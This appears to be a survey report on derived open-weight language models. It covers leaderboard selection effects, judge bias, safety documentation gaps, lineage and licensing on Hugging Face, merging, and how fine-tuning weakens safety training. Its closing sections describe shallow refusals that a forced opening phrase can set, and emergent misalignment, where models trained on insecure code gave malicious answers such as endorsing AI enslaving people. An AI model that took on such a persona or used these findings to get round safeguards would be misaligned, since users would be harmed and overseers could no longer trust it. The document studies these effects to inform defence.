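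Although people keep writing new prompts, public votes do not fully avoid the problem because some prompts recur. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single prompts that Chatbot Arena had sent to models from Cohere, where several of the researchers worked. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January, and about 9 percent appeared again either word for word or as a close paraphrase. A company that stores the prompts its models receive can therefore train on some of the prompts that will be used to test them the next month.

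To estimate the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that Arena-Hard uses a model as judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much with human voters. That is correct, but many developers of derived models report this kind of machine-judged win rate.

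The paper's best-known finding is that companies could test several versions of a model on the site under false names and publish only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Scores contain random error, so the highest of 27 will usually be too high even if all the versions are equally good. The researchers submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

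LMArena pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlap. It also disputed the paper's simulation of the gain from private testing, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena calculated that a company that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning 51.6 percent of votes instead of 50.

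New votes correct a lucky score, but they do not remove the advantage of having picked, from many private versions, the one voters like best. LMArena sees this selection as helping companies find their best model, while Singh and colleagues see it as overfitting to one website's users. Willison complained that LMArena's first reply had not addressed the selection. LMArena later said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

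The study covered only 243 public models, so most derived models never appear on the site. Their developers can still pick a score that is high by chance, as the Turkish team may have done when it chose among its checkpoints.

### Training and testing with the same judge

Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time (an invented figure). Using that judge's preferences for DPO teaches a model, among other things, to write longer answers. If the same judge then compares the trained model with the original, the trained model can win 60 percent of the time without any improvement in quality. Zephyr's high scores from GPT-4 may be partly due to this effect, since GPT-4 also supplied Zephyr's preference labels.

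The effect also occurs when the judge only wrote the answers a model was trained on. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a Mistral and a Qwen base model on each set of answers, then used the three teachers as judges. To measure the bias, they compared teachers in pairs. For each student, they averaged the win rates the two teachers gave it and calculated the percentage by which its own teacher's rate exceeded that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60 percent and Gemini gives it 40 percent, the average is 50 percent and the excess is 10 points, or 20 percent of the average. The pair's final score is the average excess for the two students.

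The bias score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6 percent with the Mistral students and 27.9 percent with the Qwen students. For the Llama and Gemini pair, the scores were 16.4 and 21.9 percent, respectively. The bias grew with the share of synthetic data in the training set and was largest for the smallest students, perhaps because small models mostly pick up surface features such as formatting.

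For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, however, the scores were close to zero. This measure only detects disagreement between two judges, so a score of zero could also mean that they share a bias. The common advice to use a judge from a different model family is sensible, but it might not have exposed a problem here.

### How many derived models report safety tests

A basic safety test gives the model a list of harmful requests and counts how many it fulfils. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 440 requests in 44 categories and comes with a small model that labels each answer as a refusal or not. Other tests use harmless requests that sound dangerous, to identify models that refuse too often.

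In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how often derived models come with safety information. They collected fine-tuned models and adapters from Hugging Face and used a Llama model to check the model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, for any explicit mention of safety aims or measures.

| Base model | Derived models | Cards that mention safety | Share |
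|---|---|---|---|
| Four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters | 2,688 | 147 | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,353 | 324 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 12 | 9.1% |

The share with an actual safety evaluation is probably lower, because cards that only stated an aim also counted. Some of the counted cards may even describe removing safeguards. Han and Takahashi list one of the models they later tested as having a safety note because its card says that it removes refusals. However, the Llama model may have missed some evaluations, and developers may have published others elsewhere.

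Popular models have fuller cards. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found safety-specific fields for 75.2 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports safety evaluations in about 65 percent of 100 cards. Neither count separates base models from derived ones, and both studies found much of the material superficial. A typical entry includes a warning that the model may produce harmful content but no description of how anyone tested it.

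### Can a base model's results stand in?

The developer of an open model usually tests only the weights it releases, so a developer who modifies the model without running safety tests cannot assume the original results still hold. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), only one of ten leading open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, came with tests of how it behaves after being deliberately fine-tuned to be harmful.

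A model's safety results do not carry over reliably to models derived from it. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often made models from five families more likely to fulfil harmful requests. In Han and Takahashi's tests of seven models derived from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, safety scores ranged from 14 points below the original model's score to 6 points above it.

Evaluation results for one model may not hold for another, even when both were made with the same recipe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama several times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. One version fulfilled 73 percent of the 440 SORRY-Bench requests, and another fulfilled 82 percent.

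A new test can also be wrong. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, and some then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text, labelled many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. For models trained on ordinary instructions, Llama Guard and the SORRY-Bench labeller could lead to different conclusions about whether fine-tuning had done harm. By Llama Guard's count, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe after training on tasks with checkable answers as they were before, but the researchers had to test them to know this.

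Running the test costs too little to justify skipping it. At Thinking Machines Lab's November 2026 prices for Qwen3-8B, training on 15,000 examples of 200 tokens for five passes costs about $6.60. Generating 500-token answers to the 440 SORRY-Bench requests costs about 13 cents, and having an equally priced model label them adds about 5 cents. The larger expense is a person's time to read a sample of the answers and check the labels.

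## How many derived models exist and how they are related

Hugging Face's Hub is the main public collection of open models. In July 2025 it hosted 1.86 million. By December 2026 it hosted more than 3 million, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese press account of the company's autumn report. These totals include base models, image generators and speech recognisers as well as adapted language models. It is hard to tell how many are derived because uploaders choose whether to name the model they started from.

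### Four kinds of link

When an uploader names a parent, the Hub records the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantization or a merge. A fine-tune comes with a complete set of weights, while an adapter needs its base model to run. A merge combines two or more parent models.

These labels describe the uploaded files better than the training method. A developer who trains with LoRA, adds the adapter to the base weights and uploads the result will probably call it a fine-tune, so the number of adapters understates how many people use LoRA. The merge label is also broad. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counts Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of a Google image model and a Qwen language model. The two have different architectures, so Nvidia must have connected them as separate parts instead of averaging their weights.

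Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 descendants of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 over five generations. Thirteen quantizations and five fine-tunes came directly from IBM's model. Only two of these 18, both fine-tunes, had recorded descendants of their own. The other 128 models all descend from those two, one of which has far more descendants than the other.

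Quantizations seldom have descendants because most people download them to run, not to train. Those published by the company Unsloth are an exception. Unsloth releases 4-bit copies of popular models for QLoRA, and developers who train on one may name it as the parent instead of the original model.

### A few very large families

Laufer and colleagues first collected the tags, licence, creation date and recorded parent of every model on the Hub. Hugging Face supplies this information in lists of at most 1,000 models, so their program went through the lists one after another. It then requested each model card separately.

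They counted 191,072 fine-tuning links and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes with the same parent. These figures give a rough measure of how unevenly fine-tunes are distributed among parents. A fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings on average, whereas it would have nine if every parent had ten fine-tunes. By the standard index of concentration, the sum of squared shares, the fine-tunes are as concentrated as if they were split evenly among about 150 parents.

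The figures cover every kind of model, and the one with the most children, FLUX.1-dev, is an image generator. Most families are shallow. Only 40,922 of the links, about a fifth, start from a model that is itself a recorded fine-tune, although a few chains are nearly 40 generations long.

### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are. They compared the words in each model's metadata, such as its task, languages, licence and software tags, and gave rare words more weight. Models from the same family had more similar metadata than models picked at random, but models derived from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

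Random changes would have made sibling models less similar to each other than to their parent. Suppose a parent has ten tags and two change at random in each child. Each child still shares eight tags with the parent, but two children share only about 6.4 with each other on average. If the same two changes occur in both children, they share all ten tags with each other and still only eight with the parent. Developers therefore seem to change the same things in the same way. For example, a base model often lists many languages, but its fine-tunes tend to list one or a few, usually English.

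The researchers did not compare weights or answers, so the comparison does not show that siblings behave alike. Some of the resemblance probably comes from software, because a training package may write the same tags for different developers' models.

### Licences and model cards

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and derived models across 320,065 links and found that they differed in 15 percent. The researchers could order the 20 most common licences so that 84 percent of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, with most of the Gemma and Llama licences near the beginning and permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 further down.

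Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits certain uses, including sexually explicit content. Developers who change this licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have neither condition. This may breach Google's terms. It also misleads the next developer, who sees a permissive licence and has no reason to check earlier models for restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Some uploaders may have picked a familiar licence without reading the original one.

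Derived models also tend to have less documentation than their parents. About 67 percent of all models had a model card. Models with recorded relatives almost always had one, but a derived model's card was on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half as long. About 30 percent of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which training packages insert. Such a card can list the learning rate without describing the contents of the training data.

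### What people download

Counting uploads gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as one with a million users. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) therefore studied downloads, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. This cutoff removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the Hub but only 2.4 percent of the downloads.

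They also had annotators identify the parents of 2,875 of the most popular models, which together received about half of all downloads. Models made by supervised fine-tuning of an existing model accounted for 21 percent of the downloads in this group, continued pretraining for 16 percent and quantization for 4 percent. Another 5 percent went to models that had already been adapted once and then underwent parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning's share of downloads rose from 0.7 percent in the years up to 2022 to 8.8 percent in 2025, and quantization's rose from almost nothing to 12.2 percent. These figures barely reflect the hundreds of thousands of adapters with a handful of users each.

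The study also sorted downloads by where each model's developer was based. It counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, to exclude automated systems that keep fetching old models.

| Developer | June 2020 to August 2025 | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without an organisation | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
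| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |

In the table, each download counts towards whoever uploaded the file. The largest recent source, with 16.4 percent, was lmstudio-community, an online group that repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers. Downloads of its repackaged Qwen models count towards online groups, not China. The table therefore understates how much people rely on base models from large companies. Hugging Face's own March 2026 analysis put China's share much higher, at 41 percent of a year's downloads, according to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*. Differences in the period covered and the counting method may have contributed to the gap.

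Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads under open-use licences was slightly lower in 2025 than before, while the share for models without a documented licence rose to 31 percent, from 17 percent in the period up to 2022. These figures are compatible with those of Laufer and colleagues, because a derived model may have a looser licence than its parent even while the most downloaded models are becoming more restricted or less well documented.

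### Merging by averaging the changes

Merging lets a developer combine the work of others without any training data or gradients. The simplest method starts from two models with the same base. If their weight changes are Δ₁ and Δ₂, the merged matrix is

W′ = W + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂)

With λ = ½, the developer averages the changes, and with λ = 1 adds them in full. Here is the average for two invented weights:

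| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Model A | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Average of A and B | 1.1 | 2.3 |

A's change of +0.4 and B's change of −0.2 to the first weight partly cancel. The second weight did not change in A, so averaging halves B's change of +0.6. If these changes made each model good at its task, the merged model may be worse at both tasks.

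Other methods are meant to reduce this loss. TIES discards the smallest changes and, where the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, keeps only those with the sign that has the larger total. In the example, it would keep A's +0.4 and B's +0.6. DARE drops some of the changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

In *HydraOpt*, Ceritli, Bohdal and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance is lost when adapters for a 1-billion-parameter Llama are merged. They trained five adapters for different tasks, such as correcting grammar and summarising. The adapters averaged 43.2 points when used separately, and the best standard merging method averaged 30.0. The model without any adapter scored 17.0, so merging kept about half of the improvement. Their method, which gives all the tasks one shared A matrix and each task its own B, scored 41.8. It needs about half the storage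 of five full adapters, whereas an ordinary merge needs a fifth.

Merging can also damage abilities the base model already had. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, combined four public adapters for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. Adding the adapters' changes in full lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 70.7 to 60.3 percent and its score on a coding test from 62.8 to 44.5 percent. Halving every change first gave 70.5 and 56.1 percent. None of the adapters alone had clearly improved the mathematics score, so even a good merge could do little more than match the original model's score on that test.

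### Adapters for the wrong base

Aharon and colleagues had originally included two defective adapters. One changed the weights so little that the model's answers stayed the same. The other's Hub page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3. The two models have matrices of the same size, so the software applied the adapter without reporting an error. Adding this adapter to a merge of the four good ones lowered the mathematics score from 61.5 to 38.1 percent.

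They then searched the Hub for adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, and randomly sampled 40 results for each. An adapter passed their audit if its configuration file named exactly the model they were testing and its total weight change (the square root of the sum of all squared changes) was larger than 1.0. Only six of the 80 passed. Eighteen did not load, and 41 of the remaining 62 named a different base model.

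An adapter could fail the audit and still work, so the results do not show that more than 90 percent of adapters are broken. An adapter for Mistral version 0.2 failed the first check even if it worked perfectly with that version. The check also compares exact names, and the researchers' reference copy of Llama came from NousResearch. If they applied the rule literally, an adapter that named Meta's own copy of the same weights would have failed too. The second check is also strict, since one of the four good adapters had a total change of just 1.07. The audit is better evidence about search results than about false declarations. Someone who searches for an adapter without reading its configuration file will often pick one for a different version of the model.

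A quick trial may not show that an adapter was made for a different base model. On ten short prompts, the adapter for the wrong Llama model changed the predictions about as much as the good adapters did. The damage became obvious only on the full mathematics test.

### What the records leave out

A missing parent declaration is harder to notice than a wrong one. In March 2026, more than 113,000 models on the Hub had a Qwen model listed as their base, while more than 200,000 repositories had Qwen's name in their tags, according to Diario TI. The second group includes Alibaba's own releases and perhaps some mislabelled models, but many of the others are probably derived models without a declared parent. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), but may also be counting undeclared models or uploads to other sites.

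Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, found a similar gap among models that handle both images and text, about 60 percent of which have no recorded parent. Cebrian treats these models as founders of new lines, but notes that many image-and-text models reuse an existing language model. Some of these founders must have parents that the Hub's records do not show.

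Companies and individuals also adapt models without uploading the results. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that people can run open models on any suitable hardware, so no central source can show how far the models have spread. Hub counts omit private models and include many abandoned uploads, so they understate how many derived models exist and overstate how many are in use.

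### Inferring lineage from the weights

If a developer does not name the parent model, an investigator with both models' weights can often identify it by subtracting one set from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, whereas two base models that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, so a close match across billions of weights cannot be a coincidence. For example, suppose three weights in a base model are 0.30, −0.12 and 0.05. If the corresponding weights in another model are 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04, the Euclidean distance between the two sets is only 0.014. If they are −0.08, 0.22 and 0.17, the distance is 0.52.

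Subtracting the base model's weights from a derived model's weights can also show how the derived model was fine-tuned. If the developer added a rank-8 adapter to a matrix, the difference for that matrix has only eight non-zero singular values, apart from rounding errors.

The distance between two models' weights does not show which model came first, but comparing three models can help. If training moved two fine-tunes each a distance of 1 from their base in unrelated directions, they are about 1.4 apart, so the base is the model closest to both of the others. Upload dates also give evidence, and Laufer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models nearer the root of a family tree tended to have larger weights.

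A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next so that the model behaves exactly as before. Subtracting the base model's weights from the derived model's then fails to show the relationship until the investigator matches up the rows. Subtraction also does not work on a separate adapter, which contains none of the base model's weights, or on a model that learned only from another model's answers.

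Methods for identifying a model's parents are hard to evaluate because researchers need to know the true parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the parents that developers declared on Hugging Face as the correct answers. A method that works on these models may do worse on models whose developers hid the parent.

### How much depends on Qwen

In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models, in a report that Constellation Research quotes. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, so Meta's was about 58,000. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. 凤凰网 reported that Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by December, which is consistent with that rate.

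Qwen's share of new derivatives is less certain. The main text of *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts it at 40 percent or more between May 2025 and March 2026, while a chart caption gives 69 percent for February 2026. The report puts Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10 percent each. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, to exclude barely used models. It still finds that Qwen's share grew throughout 2025 and that fine-tuned models became more concentrated among five families: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google's models and DeepSeek.

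Developers also rely on Chinese models other than Qwen. Hugging Face (2026) reports that most of the trending models created in 2025 came from China or were derived from a Chinese model.

Fine-tuning links can be even more concentrated among newer kinds of model. In Cebrian's data, three parents account for 48.9 percent of the links between image-and-text models. The most common parent, with 28.2 percent, is a document-reading model from the South Korean company Naver. However, these shares are based on only about 1,500 links, and the count is 1,005 elsewhere in the same paper.

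Derived models are less varied than their number suggests. Many are only quantized copies of other models. Fine-tunes of the same base model can behave very differently but still share its vocabulary, architecture and pretraining data. If the base model learned a false claim during pretraining, its descendants will probably repeat it unless later training corrects it.

"Qwen" covers more than 460 models, and a fault in one need not affect the rest, although Alibaba may have trained several of them on similar data. Developers also change base models. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 25 percent in November 2023 to 11 percent by February 2026, and Qwen had become the most popular base by June 2024. New projects can switch easily. If Alibaba stopped releasing open models, its current ones would remain available, but developers who moved to another company's base would have to retrain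 their existing adapters.

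## What later fine-tuning does to safety training

Many developers start from a chat model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Some people remove these refusals on purpose, which is inexpensive for anyone who has the weights. Others weaken them accidentally when they train the model on harmless examples for an unrelated purpose.

### Three ordinary datasets in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured accidental loss of safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The fine-tuning used three public datasets: Alpaca, Dolly (about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks) and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about pictures. To imitate a developer who gives safety no thought, they removed every example that seemed to concern it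 from the first two datasets, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly.

They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5. These are the rates before and after a single pass over the data:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 Chat |
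|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The loss of safety varied by type of request and by test. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. On a public list of 520 harmful requests, scored by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, Llama's rate after training on Alpaca rose only from 0 to 5.2 percent.

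Fine-tuning weakened safety training more with larger learning rates and smaller batches. With a batch size of 128, raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 increased Llama's harmfulness rate from 16.1 to 34.2 percent. Reducing the batch size to 16 at the higher learning rate increased it to 46.4 percent. Extra passes over the data did not increase the harmfulness rate, which was 13.0 percent after five passes. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted and become worse at answering any request, including harmful ones.

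Qi, Zeng and colleagues also trained Llama on Alpaca with LoRA, and 25.2 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with 16.1 percent after full fine-tuning. But the LoRA run used a batch size of 16 and the full run used 128. When full fine-tuning also used a batch size of 16, the figure was 23.6 percent, which leaves a gap of only about five requests out of 330. The learning rates still differed, and Alderete and colleagues found with their safety classifiers that an untuned learning rate can easily create a gap between the two methods. LoRA tends to preserve more of a model's other abilities than full fine-tuning does, but it did not visibly protect refusals here.

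### Newer models, including some that lost nothing

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, repeated the experiment on newer chat models. They fine-tuned the models on either the mathematics problems of GSM8K or a dataset that pairs plain-language questions with database queries. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

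| Model | Before | Maths, 5 passes | Maths, 20 passes | Code, 5 passes | Code, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

Fine-tuning on code appears to damage safety training far more than fine-tuning on mathematics, but the amount of training may explain part of the difference. The code dataset had eight to ten times as many examples, so if the batch size was the same, five passes over it involved at least twice as many updates as 20 passes over the mathematics problems.

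Fraser and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models varied so much between random seeds, also found that safety declined in every combination of model and dataset they tried. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on Alpaca and Dolly, using LoRA on 4-bit base models. Safety declined even though their learning rate of 0.00002 was low for an adapter. Further passes over the data either raised the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled or left it at the higher level.

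A year later, some of the same researchers got a different result with other models and data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models with LoRA. Four of their datasets had checkable answers, so they could choose, for each model and task, the version that had learned the task best. They sent each chosen version 1,840 harmful requests and counted the answers that Meta's Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

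For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 5.1 percent before training. It was 6.9 percent after training on mathematics, 3.6 percent after science questions with written reasoning, 6.5 percent after multiple-choice science and 7.8 percent after yes-or-no questions. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, started at 9.4 percent and ended between 10.7 and 17.1 percent. Qwen3 4B became much safer after mathematics training, falling from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Safety usually fell during the first two passes and then recovered, for reasons the researchers could not identify. They tried ranks of 16 and 64 but published only combined results, so the experiment does not show whether rank mattered.

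The contrast with Zhang's team is smaller than it looks. After training on the same mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.6 percent in one experiment and 6.9 in the other. The scores before training were further apart, at 1.5 and 5.1 percent, because the two teams used different requests and different judges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that training this model on these problems made it safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on 500 requests chosen for being unambiguously harmful.

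Other reports conflict just as sharply. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma model became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama refused 82 percent of harmful requests before LoRA training on harmless data and 95 percent afterwards. A higher refusal rate could still be bad for users if the model also refuses more harmless requests.

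Chen, Shen and colleagues write in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) that improving a model's capability by fine-tuning "inevitably compromises safety". Later results do not support "inevitably". Chen's team also treats the trade-off as dependent on how similar the new data are to the safety data, which fits the varied results better. Safety losses seem most consistent when developers train small models on general instructions, but nobody has varied model size, data and learning rate together in one experiment.

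### Refusals in the first few words

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested this on base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of harmful requests. When the researchers made the model begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For the Gemma 7B base model, the same words reduced the rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.

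Training on ordinary text already makes a base model unlikely to follow a refusal with instructions for breaking into a house. Safety training can therefore work by making the model likely to open with a refusal, while changing little else. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues also compared chat and base models token by token on harmful answers, and found that the probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

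The training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

If the shortcut explains accidental losses of safety, training on thousands of direct, helpful answers should make a model more likely to open all its replies directly, including replies to harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the first tokens most, but they measured this while training on harmful examples, so their result doesn't show whether ordinary data has the same effect.

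A comparison by Zhang and colleagues indirectly tests how much the first few tokens of a response matter. Llama fulfilled 1.5 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 45.0 percent after 20 passes over the code data. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data reduced the latter figure to 38.5 percent. A method from Qi and Panda's work, which also uses safety examples but is designed to make refusals depend less on the opening, reduced it to 25.0 percent. The extra improvement suggests that the first few tokens matter, but protecting them prevented less than half of the increase in harmful responses.

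### A few directions in the weights

A second explanation is that an update to a model's weights that helps with mathematics can also reduce safety. Zhang and colleagues calculated which weight changes would improve a model's refusals and which would improve its mathematics or coding, then applied singular value decomposition to both. The safety changes were concentrated in a few directions, while the task changes were spread over many. The two sets often pointed partly against each other.

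To see how, write S(W) for a measure of the model's safety. For a small weight change Δ,

S(W + Δ) ≈ S(W) + ∇S · Δ

where ∇S shows how much safety rises for a small increase in each weight. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights and ∇S is (0, 1). A task update of (3, −1) lowers safety by about 1, and an update of (3, 0) does not affect it. On this account a low rank gives no protection, because even a rank-1 adapter can point in a harmful direction.

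*AsFT* (2025) intervenes on the directions as well as measuring them. Restricting the part of each update identified as harmful reduced harmful answers while largely maintaining accuracy on the task. Restricting a different part as a comparison left the rate of harmful answers high, however strong the restriction. This is better evidence than a correlation between gradients. But *ASCENT* (2026) points out that ∇S changes as the weights move, so a direction that matters at the start of training may matter less later.

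### Ordinary forgetting

The third and simplest explanation is that a network tends to lose some of what it learned before when it learns new material, and it may forget how to refuse just as it forgets other skills. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having the 1-billion-parameter Llama write new answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then training it on those answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose much less than with the original datasets, and after one pass over the Dolly questions it was slightly safer than before.

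The fine-tuning, including the adapter and the 4-bit weights, was the same in both cases, so the new text must have caused most of the loss. This fits forgetting but doesn't rule out the other explanations. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them produces small errors and small updates. Those updates would also change the first few tokens less and move the weights less in any harmful direction.

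Forgetting alone does not explain why safety recovered during later passes in experiments by Vishnubhotla's team. The forgetting explanation also predicts that LoRA should protect refusals better than full fine-tuning does, but the one direct comparison, from 2023, does not support this. All three explanations can be partly true, since a model could forget its refusals through changes in a few directions that mostly affect how its answers begin.

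### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that has little to do with refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the security flaw. The trained model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A prompt asking for thoughts about humans and machines, for example, could produce the answer that AI should enslave people. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of the trained model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

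The researchers trained some control copies on secure code and others on examples in which the user had asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Neither kind of training had this effect, so the flawed code was not enough by itself. A plausible reading is that the model learned something general about the kind of assistant that would secretly give users unsafe code. Fraser and colleagues place the experiment between training on openly harmful data and training on harmless data. Betley's models still refused many harmful requests that a model trained to comply would have fulfilled, so a standard refusal test could miss the problem.

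The effect was weaker in the open models they tested, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for coding. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues obtained a stronger effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40 percent of the answers to general questions were misaligned, and 99 percent were coherent. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, some with as few as half a billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it. Such an adapter can store very little detailed knowledge, but a change in general attitude may not require much capacity.

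It is unclear how often this happens outside such experiments. Betley's headline rate comes from questions chosen to reveal the effect, and the rate was much lower on a wider set. Another language model judged the answers, and some of the trained open models often wrote incoherent text, which makes their rates harder to interpret. The training sets also consisted entirely of bad examples, whereas a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer service records will have some bad answers among many good ones. These experiments do not give a rate for that case.

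The misalignment may also be easy to reverse. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. But a developer has to notice the problem first, and would probably miss it if they tested only the task the model was trained for.

### Safety examples and smaller updates

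The simplest remedy is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 50,000 Alpaca examples:

| Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

Adding 250 examples lengthened training by about half a percent and removed more than a third of the loss. Adding more hardly helped, and the rate stayed at around four times the original 5.5 percent. The researchers suggest that supervised examples cannot fully replace the reinforcement learning behind the original refusals.

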